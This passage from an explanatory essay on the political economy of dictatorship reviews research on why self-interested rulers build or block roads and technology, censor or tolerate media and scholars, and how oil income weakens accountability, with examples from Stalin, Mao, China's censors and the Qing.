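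A larger encompassing interest can make the group less willing to build the road, although Olson would expect it to make the group behave better. If the group receives 80 percent of output, its gain from the road rises to 200. But losing power would now cut its share from 80 percent to 20, instead of from 60 to 40. That drop is three times as large, so the expected loss rises to about 300 and the full cost of the road to 400.

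Robinson finds that a larger stake is sure to improve policy only when power is worth so little that outsiders wouldn't take it if they could. When power is worth more than that, a larger stake can make policy better or worse. Patience can also make policy worse, because a patient group cares more about keeping power. But if roads last for many years, patience also makes them more attractive, and Robinson treats which effect is stronger as an empirical question.

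The group can't rely on the outsiders' promise of compensation because of the commitment problem, but it can sometimes make itself safer by making a concession immediately. For example, Robinson attributes land reform in South Korea and Taiwan partly to their rulers' fear of a communist uprising.

His evidence comes mainly from dictators who owned much of their countries. Rafael Trujillo, who ruled the Dominican Republic from 1930 to 1961, eventually controlled about 85 percent of its economy and owned 60 percent of its land. He avoided building roads that would have connected villages to the modern economy. Haiti had 500 miles of road in 1959, early in the Duvalier family's rule, and 370 ten years later. Mobutu's Zaire had only 6,000 miles of road left by the late 1970s, down from 90,000 at independence.

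Roads also decay when officials steal the money for repairs, so neglect alone doesn't prove that a ruler feared roads. Cameroon is a more convincing case because its first president, Ahmadou Ahidjo, refused to pave the road between the two largest cities, and another into the western highlands, to hold back the economic power of particular groups. Robinson answers the objection that dictators need roads for their troops by arguing that many deliberately keep their armies weak, since a strong army could depose them. He chose several of his cases because they were notorious, so we can't infer from them how often fear of losing power causes bad policy. They do show that a huge personal stake in a country is not enough to produce good policy.

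### Who blocks a new technology?

Acemoglu and Robinson ask when a ruler will block a new technology or legal reform that would make everyone more productive. In their model, citizens replace a ruler if they expect to be better off under someone else, even after the cost of replacing him. They are more content with a ruler who allows the technology. But new industries may enrich his opponents or gather discontented workers in cities, and he may no longer know where threats to his rule will come from.

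Let m be the ruler's advantage over his challengers once the technology has arrived. Suppose that it raises output by 10 percent, and that his advantage is three times as large if he keeps it out. His chance of staying in power is then

½ + m if he allows the technology, and

½ + 3m − 0.1 if he blocks it,

up to a maximum of 1. The 0.1 is there because a challenger can offer the technology that the ruler withholds. Since power is worth 10 percent more with the technology, he allows it if 1.1 times the first chance is at least as large as the second.

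| Ruler's advantage, m | Chance of staying if he allows the technology | Chance of staying if he blocks it | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 40 percent | allows it |
| 0.1 | 60 percent | 70 percent | blocks it |
| 0.3 | 80 percent | 100 percent | blocks it |
| 0.5 | 100 percent | 100 percent | allows it |

Rulers block progress when they are only partly entrenched. A ruler who isn't entrenched at all has to innovate because his people will probably replace him otherwise, while a fully entrenched ruler can innovate without risking his power.

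The rulers in the last two rows are equally safe as long as nothing changes, but only one would still be safe after a new technology arrived. Their current security alone therefore doesn't show which one would welcome it. Even the entrenched ruler charges the highest tax he can collect, so his subjects keep only their usual share of the gain from the technology.

A foreign threat makes blocking less attractive, because a backward country is easier to invade. Acemoglu and Robinson use this point and the pattern in the table to explain why some countries industrialized much earlier than others. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated industrial output per person, with Britain in 1900 set at 100. In 1800, Germany was at 8, Austria-Hungary at 7 and Russia at 6. By 1913, they were at 85, 32 and 20.

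British landowners controlled politics when industry began to grow, and the House of Lords protected their position for another century. They didn't resist industrialization, even though it lowered the value of their land. Acemoglu and Robinson reason that people who keep political power can use it to claim part of the gains, so they care more about losing power than about losing money. In Prussia, the great landowners opposed factories in the east during the first half of the nineteenth century because they feared socialism. They became more favourable after 1850, as an alliance with the industrialists made their power safer.

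The Russian and Austrian monarchs had the power to block industry and, on this account, were too insecure to welcome it. By 1850 Russia had 501 kilometres of railway and Britain had 9,797, according to figures Robinson cites. After Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, Alexander II began a large railway programme and freed the serfs. Industry brought unrest in the cities and contributed to the revolution of 1905, so the earlier tsars had reason to fear it. Japan's rulers began to industrialize after an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. The new government stripped the great lords of their power and left much of industry to a few families with close ties to it, which limited the political danger.

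Acemoglu and Robinson call these interpretations "necessarily speculative". No one has measured how secure each elite was, and the model can explain a country's success by either strong competition or strong entrenchment. Britain could almost be an example of both, since its landowners were secure but had to share power in Parliament. The cases therefore support the claim that some rulers feared progress better than the claim that moderately secure rulers feared it most.

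### Why do some dictators develop their countries anyway?

South Korea's military rulers presided over rapid growth, which created a middle class that later helped to end their rule. Park (2024), in *A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship*, suggests why a selfish dictator might take this risk. The dictator in the model taxes industry and decides how much of the revenue to invest in infrastructure. The investment creates skilled jobs, and parents pay for more schooling so their children can compete for them. Educated children are more likely to adopt democratic values and join protests, which makes the dictator more likely to fall.

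In a poor country, few people have much education, so the dictator can invest to raise his future revenue at little risk. As the country develops, further investment becomes more dangerous for him, so he invests less. Eventually he spends only enough to replace what wears out, and the economy settles at a middling level.

There are two exceptions. If he is likely to fall whatever he does, or if investment costs too much, he takes what he can and the economy decays. If educated people pose no special threat and investment pays well enough, he develops the country fully. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which a ruler who can't be removed has no reason to fear a reform.

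Park also compares dictators who look different numbers of periods ahead. One who considers only the next period ignores the revenue that a new road will bring after that, so he may invest too little, as Olson would expect. But among dictators who look at least two periods ahead and fear the middle class, those who look further choose a less developed economy, because they are considering more future years in power, all of which a large middle class would put at risk.

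The historical evidence for this is weak. Park argues that the South Korean dictator Park Chung-hee governed less well after he changed the constitution in 1972 to prolong his rule, but the economy kept growing fast for most of the 1970s. Park also cites the poverty of North Korea under its hereditary rulers, but central planning could explain that without any difference in time horizons.

The model assumes that education makes people readier to rebel, and economists still disagree about whether growth leads to democracy at all. A dictator can also weaken both links. China's government shifted some of its students' political beliefs by changing the school curriculum, and other governments have won over the middle class with state jobs. Singapore became rich without its ruling party losing power. A ruler who can control an educated public has less reason to keep his country poor, though he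 may control it by limiting what people can read and say.

### How Stalin took so much

A ruler who fears losing power may give up revenue he would like to have. The economist Tyler Cowen questions whether rulers care that much about revenue. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?*, he objects that Olson treats a ruler much like a profit-maximizing business. He suggests that Stalin and Mao may have been maximizing their personal power or something even more idiosyncratic. Both ruled for decades and died in office, so a short reign alone cannot easily explain their conduct.

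Olson thought Stalin's rule supported his theory. In *Power and Prosperity*, he asked how the Soviet state could take such a large part of what people produced without destroying their willingness to work. By nationalizing industry, Stalin gained control of all its receipts. He then kept basic wages low and the prices of necessities high, so people had to work hard just to live. But he let them keep most of what they earned for any extra output.

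Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 in a normal week and the state pays him 30, which is barely enough to live on. If he produces another 20, the state pays him 18 of that. The state then takes 72 of the 120, or 60 percent. An ordinary tax of 60 percent would leave him only 8 of the last 20, and he might not bother to produce it.

Skilled workers paid even more. Someone who produced 200 in a normal week might receive a basic wage of 35, since a small premium was enough to make people take the harder job. The state would take more than 80 percent of his normal output while still rewarding him for extra work. Olson thought no government could do this if it applied the same laws to everyone. The political scientist David Woodruff, reviewing the book, pointed out that a tax on food has a similar effect, because poor people spend a larger share of their income on it.

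According to The Mises Review's *Power and Prosperity, by Mancur Olson* (2000), much of the surplus went into armaments, as Olson's remarks about rulers' desire for military power would suggest. That desire is consistent with his mathematics, because a ruler who prefers tanks to palaces needs revenue just as much, so he has the same reason to tax heavily and to build roads that pay for themselves.

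Murrell and Olson (1991), in *The Devolution of Centrally Planned Economies*, estimated that planned economies did relatively well in the early postwar years, given how far they had to catch up, and then fell behind market economies. They attributed the early growth to the dictator's encompassing interest and the later decline to subordinates who learned to collude and hide information from the centre. Factory managers, for instance, wanted easy targets, so they had reason to conceal how much they could produce.

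Woodruff accepted Olson's account of Soviet wages but not of the decline. He objected that ministries already lobbied effectively under Stalin and that factories traded outside the plan as widely in the 1930s as in the 1980s. If so, growing collusion can't be the main cause of the decline. But it would also mean that Stalin was pursuing his encompassing interest through officials who misled him from the start.

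### Can a love of power explain the rest?

Some of what Stalin did is hard to explain as an attempt to collect more revenue. His government kept taking grain from the peasants during the famine of 1932 and 1933, which killed millions of them. In 1937 and 1938, his police shot about 680,000 people. The victims included many of the army's senior commanders, although Stalin expected a major war.

A purge may still make sense for a ruler who cares only about income, if it makes him safer. By the earlier arithmetic, he could permanently give up a fifth of his income to cut his risk of removal from 5 percent to 4 and be no worse off. But this explanation requires a real or imagined threat. Stalin may have believed that his generals would overthrow him, though he had already defeated his main rivals by then.

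Mao's record raises a similar difficulty. He began the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialize China quickly, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. He may partly have misjudged how to reach his goal, because officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The Cultural Revolution of 1966 fits Olson's theory less well. Mao encouraged students to attack officials of his own party, and the upheaval closed universities and disrupted industry.

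Olson argued that the Cultural Revolution helped China's later growth by breaking up entrenched interest groups, much as defeat in war had done in Japan and West Germany. Woodruff replied that the economic problems Olson blamed on such groups, including inflation and excessive investment, were worse in China afterwards than in the Soviet Union under Leonid Brezhnev. Even if Olson was right, most of the benefit came after Mao's death, so it can hardly have been his reason for launching the Cultural Revolution.

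The economist Ronald Wintrobe made rulers' differing aims part of his theory in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). He distinguished four types of dictator by what they want and by how they combine repression with loyalty:

- A tinpot wants to live well and uses only as much repression as he needs to stay in office.
- A totalitarian wants as much power over people as he can get, and relies on both heavy repression and strong loyalty.
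- A tyrant stays in power through repression, with little loyalty.
- A timocrat cares about his people, who are loyal to him with little repression.

The first two types respond differently to prosperity. If good harvests make people more loyal, a tinpot is safer than he needs to be and can ease his repression, while a totalitarian can use the extra loyalty to gain more control and may become more repressive. Olson's argument for a secure ruler would then apply much better to a dictator who wants wealth than to one who wants power.

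Defending Olson by saying that Stalin and Mao were also self-interested, but wanted power, keeps the assumption that rulers are selfish while giving up the reason for thinking that selfishness protects anyone. If building a steelworks and starving a province both count as seeking power, the theory no longer predicts which one a ruler will choose.

We can predict how a ruler who wants power will act only if we say beforehand what kind of power he wants. Power over other countries requires an army and an economy that can pay for it, so a ruler who wants it has much the same interest in output as Olson's bandit. Power over his own people may require much less, and poor, scattered subjects may be easier to control. Wintrobe's distinction also suggests that a ruler who represses people only to protect his income should stop when the danger has passed, while one who values control for its own sake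 will continue. Stalin's terror looks more like the second case, unless he believed in the plots his police reported.

When rulers sacrifice prosperity to such aims, their countries usually fall behind, and a rival at home or abroad becomes more likely to replace them. This danger helped to change Russian policy after the Crimean War. A ruler whom nobody could remove would not share Francis's fear of railways, but he could also ruin his country for some other goal and keep his throne. He would look after his subjects' prosperity only to the extent that it helped him get something he wanted.

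## Would a self-interested ruler allow free inquiry and dissent?

Research can help a ruler get almost anything he wants, including revenue, weapons and a longer life. An agricultural institute that raises his subjects' income also raises his tax receipts, so he has the same reason to fund it as to build a road.

A self-interested ruler also needs to hear bad news, because he can't correct failures he doesn't know about. The economist Amartya Sen, who argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has suffered a major famine, quoted Mao Zedong on this point. In 1962, after the famine of the Great Leap Forward, Mao told party officials that without democracy they could not know what was happening below them. Mao mainly meant open discussion within the party, and he didn't tolerate much of it for long.

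Free inquiry and dissent also let subjects find out how many of them want the ruler gone, and organize against him. The danger to him depends on what they discuss. People can do technical research, such as breeding hardier wheat, without questioning anyone's conduct. Criticism of officials exposes a governor who steals or a hospital without medicine, which may help the ruler who appointed those officials. When subjects argue about who should rule, and for what purpose, they question his own position.

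### Roads without newspapers

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2005), in *Development and Democracy*, use the term "coordination goods" for public goods that greatly help political opponents to organize but have relatively little effect on economic growth. They list four:

- political rights, such as free speech and peaceful protest
- broader human rights, such as freedom to travel and freedom from arbitrary arrest
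- a diverse and largely unregulated press
- broad access to higher education.

An opposition has to spread information, recruit members, choose leaders and agree on a plan, and each coordination good, such as a free press, makes some of that easier. Roads, clinics and primary schools help opponents too, but a ruler who withholds them loses much more output and angers many more people. So he can ban newspapers but still build roads, and he doesn't have to keep his country as poor as Mobutu or Trujillo did. Fidel Castro greatly improved Cuba's health care and Kim Jong Il's government aimed to raise North Korean literacy above 95 percent, while both suppressed coordination goods.

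Cost doesn't explain the difference. Allowing free speech costs less than building a railway, and a government that jams broadcasts and prints propaganda may spend more suppressing a free press than it would allowing one.

In a study of about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999, Bueno de Mesquita and Downs found that press freedom and civil liberties reduced an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year by about 15 to 20 percent, while other public goods either made no difference or helped it survive. These freedoms would cut a ruler's 90 percent chance of survival to roughly 75 percent, raising his yearly risk of removal from 10 percent to about 25 percent. Even a perfectly patient ruler would need about two and a half times his present income to make up for that added risk.

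This result probably overstates the danger, because a government that is already losing power may be unable to silence the press. That makes the size of the effect more doubtful than its direction.

Higher education fits the theory less well. China's universities admitted about one million new students in 1998 and about six million ten years later, with no sign that the Communist Party was loosening its hold. Most rulers need engineers and doctors, so a ruler may prefer to expand universities and control what people say in them.

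The study also found that countries could sustain substantial growth while suppressing coordination goods, except at the highest levels of income. One possible reason is that a poor country can copy what others have discovered, while a rich one has to discover more for itself. If so, a ruler has more to gain from free inquiry as his country catches up, though he might never have reason to allow it if his country can keep copying from freer ones.

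### Why a ruler might want some newspapers

In 2009 the economists Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin offered a reason for a selfish ruler to accept some of the risk. He can't watch all his officials, and they won't report their own failures. Free media would show him which officials govern badly, but it would also show his subjects. Egorov and his colleagues predicted that rulers without oil or similar income would allow freer media, because they depend more on competent government.

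Suppose that a free press would make officials work harder and so raise tax revenue from 10 million coins a year to 12 million, but would also raise the ruler's annual risk of removal from 5 percent to 5.5 percent. If he lives only on taxes and is perfectly patient, power is worth 200 million to him without a free press and 218 million with one, so he allows it. If he also receives 40 million a year from oil, power is worth 1,000 million without a free press and 945 million with one, so he doesn't allow it. The free press raises tax revenue by the same amount in both cases, but with oil the added risk of removal threatens a much larger income.

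Egorov and his colleagues found that the media were less free in countries with more oil. The relationship was strongest outside democracies, and it held after they allowed for lasting differences between countries. This supports Olson's logic, since a ruler who depends on his subjects' output seems to let them say more. But oil money also pays for police and for bribes to editors, so oil-rich rulers' weaker need for information may not fully explain the finding.

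A ruler can allow a partly free press. *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2014) models a government that permits investigative reporting on low-ranking officials and adjusts how much it allows according to the level of discontent. China Central Television, which the Communist Party supervises closely, began a programme in 1994 that included investigations of corrupt officials.

An example shows why a limit can work. In a country of 100 districts, 10 have serious grievances in an ordinary year, 25 in a bad year and 60 in a disastrous year. Each district that joins a revolt adds one percentage point to its chance of success, and a district with a grievance joins only if it thinks that chance is better than even. If newspapers reported every grievance, 60 districts would revolt in a disastrous year.

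Suppose the government now stops all such reporting after the twentieth story. People who have read 20 stories know that the year is either bad or disastrous, but not which. If bad years are four times as common as disastrous ones, people in a district with a grievance will estimate a revolt's chance of success at about 38 percent and stay quiet. The ruler still learns of every failing district in an ordinary year and four-fifths of them in a bad one.

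In a disastrous year the ruler learns of only a third, so he is least informed when his people are suffering badly. The scheme also requires the government to restrict journalists to local news, because if they could freely cover national politics, people could judge the state of the whole country without counting local scandals.

A ruler may permit complaints without intending to remedy them. In *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression*, a government lets its citizens speak more freely than they would under complete censorship so that it can use what they say to decide when to spend money on repression.

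Partial censorship can also separate a ruler's supporters from his opponents. In *Segment and Rule*, Heo and Zerbini (2026) study a government that controls how hard it is to get around its internet censorship, for instance by making the necessary software easy or hard to obtain. When getting around it is easy enough, opponents do so and read independent news, and they obey the government if the news is good. Supporters don't bother, so they see only propaganda and obey in any case. Heo and Zerbini show that this wins more obedience than blocking everything, since opponents who could read only propaganda would have no independent report to persuade them. Gaps in censorship are therefore not necessarily a sign that a ruler is weak or tolerant.

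### Popularity instead of terror

Many recent dictators have killed and jailed fewer people than their predecessors did. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, collected figures on leaders who took power after 1945 and spent at least five years ruling a non-democracy.

| Share of dictators | Took power in an earlier decade | Took power in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62 percent (1980s) | 28 percent |
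| More than 1,000 political prisoners in the worst year | 59 percent (1970s) | 16 percent |
| Accused of torturing political prisoners or detainees | 96 percent (1980s) | 74 percent |

Human rights groups have become better at detecting abuses, so the true decline may be larger. The fall in killings is also steeper if one leaves out countries with civil wars.

Guriev and Treisman attribute the change to a different way of holding power. Most people can't directly observe whether their ruler is competent, so he persuades them that he is. Mass violence would spoil that impression. A smaller, better-informed group can see his failures, so he buys their silence or censors them. Opinion polls fit this account. In democracies, highly educated people are more likely than others to approve of their government, while in authoritarian states they tend to be more critical.

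A ruler who stops shooting people helps his subjects a great deal, but he may do much less for free inquiry. He can leave most people alone because they know little about how he governs. He most needs to silence those who do know, such as journalists and economists.

In Peru in the 1990s, President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, paid television stations millions of dollars in bribes to slant their coverage. In 2000 a small cable channel that he hadn't paid showed a video of him bribing a politician, and the government soon collapsed. This gives a self-interested ruler good reason to control even small outlets.

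Such rulers can also return to open repression when persuasion fails. Guriev and Treisman suggest that this may have happened in Turkey, where the government detained tens of thousands of people after an attempted coup in 2016. Freedom under a popular ruler may last only as long as his popularity, and Melnick and colleagues find that freedom of assembly shrinks the longer a leader stays in office.

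### What did China's censors delete?

China's censorship is so extensive that researchers can infer what the censors are trying to prevent. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before Xi Jinping became the country's leader. Their software downloaded posts before the censors could read them, then checked later which had disappeared. The researchers found 87 sudden bursts of discussion across 85 topic areas and traced each to an event.

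The censors removed about 13 percent of all posts. The share they removed was on average 27 percentage points higher during bursts of posts about protests, or about people who had organized them, than at other times. The share was slightly lower than usual during bursts about government policy or other news.

In the discussions the researchers examined closely, whether a post attacked or supported the government made no measurable difference to whether the censors removed it. They removed about 80 percent of the posts on each side about two events that involved crowds or violence and about the arrest of the dissident artist Ai Weiwei. In three policy controversies, over the one-child policy, corruption and food prices, they removed about 10 percent of the posts on each side.

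Individual cases show the pattern. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a false rumour that the iodine in salt protects against radiation sent crowds to the shops in Zhejiang province. The rumour had nothing to do with politics, but the censors removed much of the discussion. On a local site in Wenzhou, they deleted all the posts supporting an environmental campaigner, probably because he had a record of organizing people, even though the central government backed him. Yet they left up a post that named a city and called its government shameless and inhumane, and another that accused the Communist Party of breaking its promise of democracy.

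There were two exceptions. The censors constantly removed pornography and criticism of censors. The second exception suggests that people who restrict speech for a ruler also use that power to protect themselves.

King and colleagues concluded that the government wanted to prevent collective action and didn't mind criticism. But they could study only what people had posted. Their figures leave out arrests, posts that were blocked automatically, and people who kept silent for fear of punishment. Those who wanted to argue against one-party rule probably had the most reason to keep quiet.

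Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, also found that many of the posts dated from periods when the government was asking the public to criticize its draft policies. Censors who leave up criticism their superiors requested may still delete unsolicited criticism. After reanalysing the data, they defended only a more cautious version of the original claim.

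King and colleagues then ran an experiment in which they wrote posts themselves, and again found that the censors mainly targeted collective action. Shao (2018), in *The Dilemma of Criticism*, objected that three of the four protest-related events in the experiment also challenged the party's right to rule, so the experiment couldn't show which of the two the censors were targeting. He asked about 60 Chinese journalists and editors to rate the sensitivity of invented news stories from 1 (reporters could cover the story freely) to 7 (no outlet would publish it). Each person saw one randomly chosen version of each story. In one story, for example, the corrupt official was either the director of a provincial department or a minister in the central government.

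| What the story criticizes | Average score if the story doesn't involve collective action | Average score if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failures of government | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Serious failures of government | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| The party's rule or senior figures, with minor failures | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| The party's rule or senior figures, with serious failures | 4.5 | 4.8 |

A story was more sensitive if it challenged the party, even if nobody was likely to protest. A serious government failure, such as an accident with many deaths, made little difference by itself, but it made a story that already challenged the party more sensitive.

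The respondents weren't censors or a representative sample of journalists, and most worked for commercial outlets, but random assignment makes the comparison between versions fairly reliable. The scores also show how narrow the permitted criticism is, because Shao counts an attack on a high-ranking official as a challenge to the party. The ruler wants to hear about theft by county officials, but a scandal about a minister reflects badly on the people who promoted him.

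The government has since allowed less criticism of its performance. *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020) describes a crackdown on economic journalism, including arrests of people who reported bad economic news. The Diplomat's *No Bears Allowed* (2023) reports that censors had begun to target discussion of inequality, youth unemployment and poverty among old people. In June 2023 the social media platform Weibo blocked Wu Xiaobo, a financial commentator with nearly five million followers. That August the government stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate, which had reached a record high. It later resumed publication, using a new method to calculate the rate.

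Local officials have their own reasons to hide bad news, so a ruler who uses journalists to watch officials has to protect the journalists from them. *Freedom of Expression* (2024), by the CECC, a US government commission on China, describes pressure even on journalists at party and state outlets, including a case in March 2024 in which local security personnel obstructed reporting.

Technical research can become sensitive in the same way when it studies people whom the government has failed to provide for. Qiu Fengxian, a sociologist at Anhui Normal University, sent out 2,500 questionnaires and interviewed 200 people for a study of ageing migrant workers. A video of her lecture on the results drew wide attention in July 2023, and China Digital Times, which archives deleted material, lists it among the content that censors removed that year.

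### When rulers persecuted scholars

The emperors of China's Qing dynasty persecuted writers whom they suspected of disloyalty, mostly between the 1660s and the 1780s. The dynasty's founders were Manchus who had conquered the country, and a scholar could be put to death for a careless phrase about the previous dynasty. In an early case, the government executed about 70 people over an unauthorized history.

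The economists Mark Koyama and Melanie Meng Xue compared places where the government had persecuted a scholar with similar places where it hadn't. Fewer people sat the civil service examinations after a persecution. The economists also used the 1982 census, which recorded whether old people could read, to estimate that literacy early in the twentieth century was about 2 to 4 percentage points lower in the affected places. In later work, they found that the number of local charities fell by 38 percent in each decade after a persecution, perhaps because people became afraid to join anything. The literacy estimate is less certain than the immediate effects because it spans more than a century. But it suggests that a ruler who only wants to silence a few critics can do much wider damage.

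The Qing cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that a long time horizon produces tolerance. The persecutions peaked under the Qianlong emperor, who reigned for sixty years and passed the throne to his son. He had good reason to care about his country's later prosperity, but he also had a dynasty to protect, and he could not easily have seen that frightened families were teaching fewer children to read.

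Fabio Blasutto and David de la Croix estimated how the Catholic Church's censorship affected scholarship in Italy. They collected data on members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, including which ones the Church censored. Judging by their publications, the censored scholars were at first better than the rest, but the gap shrank over time. They fitted a mathematical model to this pattern and concluded that censorship reduced their measure of the average scholar's output by about 30 percent. They attributed half of the loss to books that others could no longer read, and half to talented people choosing safer subjects.

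The second half matters most for a ruler who hopes to ban political argument but keep the science, because he can license every useful book and still lose the people who would have written the next ones. The exact figure depends on the model, however. The Church was also defending doctrine rather than tax revenue, so its record shows the harm censorship does but not what a revenue-seeking ruler would choose.

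The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that Europe's division into rival states protected new ideas, because a writer in trouble with one ruler could often move to another's territory or publish there. Descartes spent much of his working life in the Dutch Republic, and Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in Paris. Galileo was under house arrest near Florence when a Leiden publisher published his last great work on physics in 1638. Rulers also competed to attract famous scholars, who brought prestige and useful skills.

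Rivalry between states can't be sufficient, since India was also divided for long periods. Mokyr argues that Europe differed because its scholars shared a single community of readers and correspondents, so an author banned in one country kept his audience in the others. On this account, rulers tolerated dissent partly out of self-interest, but that interest depended on having neighbours, because a ruler whose critics had nowhere to go could persecute them without losing their work to a rival.

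### Innovation without political freedom

Autocracies can still innovate, and some research thrives because it helps a ruler weaken dissent and stay in power. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after local unrest, and that places that had bought more of it then had less unrest. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more software for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export.

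Facial recognition is an unusually favourable case because police forces want the product and can give its makers plenty of work. The study doesn't show that repression helps innovation in general, or that a freer China would have innovated less.

In *Autocracy 2.0* (2025), the political scientist Jennifer Lind argues that China's leaders, like Singapore's before them, practised "smart" authoritarianism. They allowed enough education, private business and contact with the world for companies to innovate, and kept political control by subtler means than mass terror. China became a technological leader even though many observers had expected dictatorship to prevent it, and its success in electric cars and batteries makes it hard to argue that technical innovation requires political freedom.

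Lind explains how an autocracy can balance control against growth, but this may still require rulers who know when to stop tightening control, and there is no guarantee that any particular ruler will. Chinese companies also benefited from science published in freer countries and from students who trained there. Their success is therefore weaker evidence about how well research would do if no country allowed open debate.

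Stalin's government spared physics but not genetics. His police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, one of the world's leading plant geneticists, who died in prison in 1943. In 1948 the government suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, who rejected it and promised quick improvements in farming. Officials planned a similar campaign against modern physics in 1949 but called it off. Historians usually attribute this to the atomic bomb project, which needed the physicists.

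A ruler's interest in the results of research doesn't protect researchers if he can't recognize good work. Stalin had a strong interest in better harvests as well as in bombs, but he could judge a bomb by whether it exploded. A bad harvest has many possible causes, so Lysenko could blame the weather or sabotage. To tell that Lysenko was wrong, Stalin would have needed geneticists who could safely say so.

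### Which freedoms does his revenue protect?

A ruler who lives on his subjects' output has a clear reason to protect technical research. The reason is strongest when the work pays off within his time horizon, gives opponents little help and can't be copied from abroad. It is weaker for research into poverty, public opinion or history, because the findings may embarrass him.

The ruler's reason to permit criticism of officials is more conditional. Such criticism helps him collect more revenue when officials steal from him or mislead him, but he will want to stop it when it extends to his close associates or shows people how widespread their grievances are. He may also replace journalists with inspectors or electronic surveillance, so that only he learns what his officials are doing. Subjects would then lose the freedom to criticize officials, which he had allowed only because it was useful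 to him.

A self-interested ruler who allows argument about who should rule usually puts his revenue at risk, even when the argument would make the country richer. In the first worked example, a government that acted for everyone would have more than doubled the country's output. If someone persuaded the country to adopt such a government, the ruler would lose his entire surplus.

Myerson's ruler, who permits political freedom to reassure investors, is an exception. But the freedom reassures them only because it could make him lose power. A ruler who couldn't lose power, or who didn't need investors, wouldn't have this reason to permit it.

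Catherine the Great of Russia supported free inquiry but punished dissent. She ruled for 34 years, corresponded with Voltaire, supported the Academy of Sciences and had herself inoculated against smallpox in 1768 to encourage others. Early in her reign she invited essays on whether peasants should own property. In 1790, a year after the French Revolution began, the customs official Alexander Radishchev published a book that attacked serfdom and warned of revolt. A court sentenced him to death, and Catherine commuted the sentence to exile in Siberia. Russia kept serfdom for another seven decades. The economists Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that farm productivity rose substantially after its abolition.

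## Does a ruler protect people whose work he does not need?

Olson's ruler looks after his subjects because he taxes what they produce, so he has reason to look after each of them only to the extent that they add to his income.

Suppose a weaver pays 50 coins a year in tax and the ruler spends 30 on protecting and educating her. Without that spending she would produce nothing he could tax, so he gains 20. Then a machine replaces her, and she earns so little from odd jobs that her tax falls to 5. The ruler now loses 25 coins a year by protecting and educating her, so if he cares only about revenue, he will stop.

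His encompassing interest in the country may grow at the same time. If the machine yields 200 coins in tax, he has more reason to want order, roads and power stations. Some of this will help the weaver too, since police who keep thieves away from a factory also make the street outside safer. But he no longer gains by paying for her school or clinic, and he may want the land and electricity she uses. If a machine could use them to earn him 8 coins in tax, he gains by taking them.

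A subject whose work the ruler doesn't need can still buy things, but this gives him no financial reason to protect her if he has to supply the money. If he gives her 100 coins and gets 20 back in sales tax, he is 80 coins worse off. Olson compared the stationary bandit to a rancher who waters his cattle. The rancher does this because he profits from them, and he loses that reason to keep them alive if he switches to growing wheat.

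### Oil money and accountability

Some rulers have already had large incomes that depended little on their subjects' work. A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, rather than on taxing its people's work. The idea goes back to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner, 2021) recounts Mahdavy's observation that a government with oil money can grow without taxing its citizens. It can therefore act independently of them, and can more easily bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

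Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed the hundreds of studies that followed. He found strong evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. Between 1960 and 2008, no dictatorship with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became democratic. The combined results of 246 estimates from 29 studies also showed that oil reduces democracy. Other minerals don't consistently have this effect.

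The usual explanation is that people demand less of a government that doesn't tax them. In an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, exposure to taxation led people to monitor public officials more closely, while a windfall did not. Oil thus weakens the protection of subjects by giving the ruler less reason to make them productive and giving them less reason to watch what he does with the money. It also makes power more valuable, so he has more reason to spend money on keeping it.

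Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the link between oil and dictatorship in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that earlier researchers had mistaken lasting differences between countries for effects of oil. They followed countries over time, using data from as early as 1800, and found no general tendency for resources to hold back democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that rulers didn't get the oil money for most of this period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries, and then governments nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. This fits the theory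 well, because it suggests that the effect depends on the ruler's income rather than on how much oil the country has.

But the pattern varies a great deal by region. Smith and Waldner note that Latin America's oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, while those in the Middle East have not. They argue that the evidence for an oil curse comes overwhelmingly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that it disappears after a correction for the unusual way the smallest of them survived as separate states. Oil money has probably helped some dictators stay in power since the 1970s, but it probably does not do so everywhere.

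### Why do some oil states look after their people?

A ruler can keep power without neglecting his subjects, so evidence about democracy doesn't settle how he treats them. Most studies link oil to worse health and education. But Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, object that most of them compare countries with similar incomes. Oil itself raises a country's income, so these studies compare oil states with countries that grew rich in other ways, which makes the oil states look worse. A few studies that avoid this problem find that natural resources improve health and education.

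Norway is the best-known success. It had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades before it found oil, and its voters could insist on a share of the proceeds. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. But oil supplies only about 30 percent of the government's revenue, compared with about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, so the government still depends heavily on its people's work.

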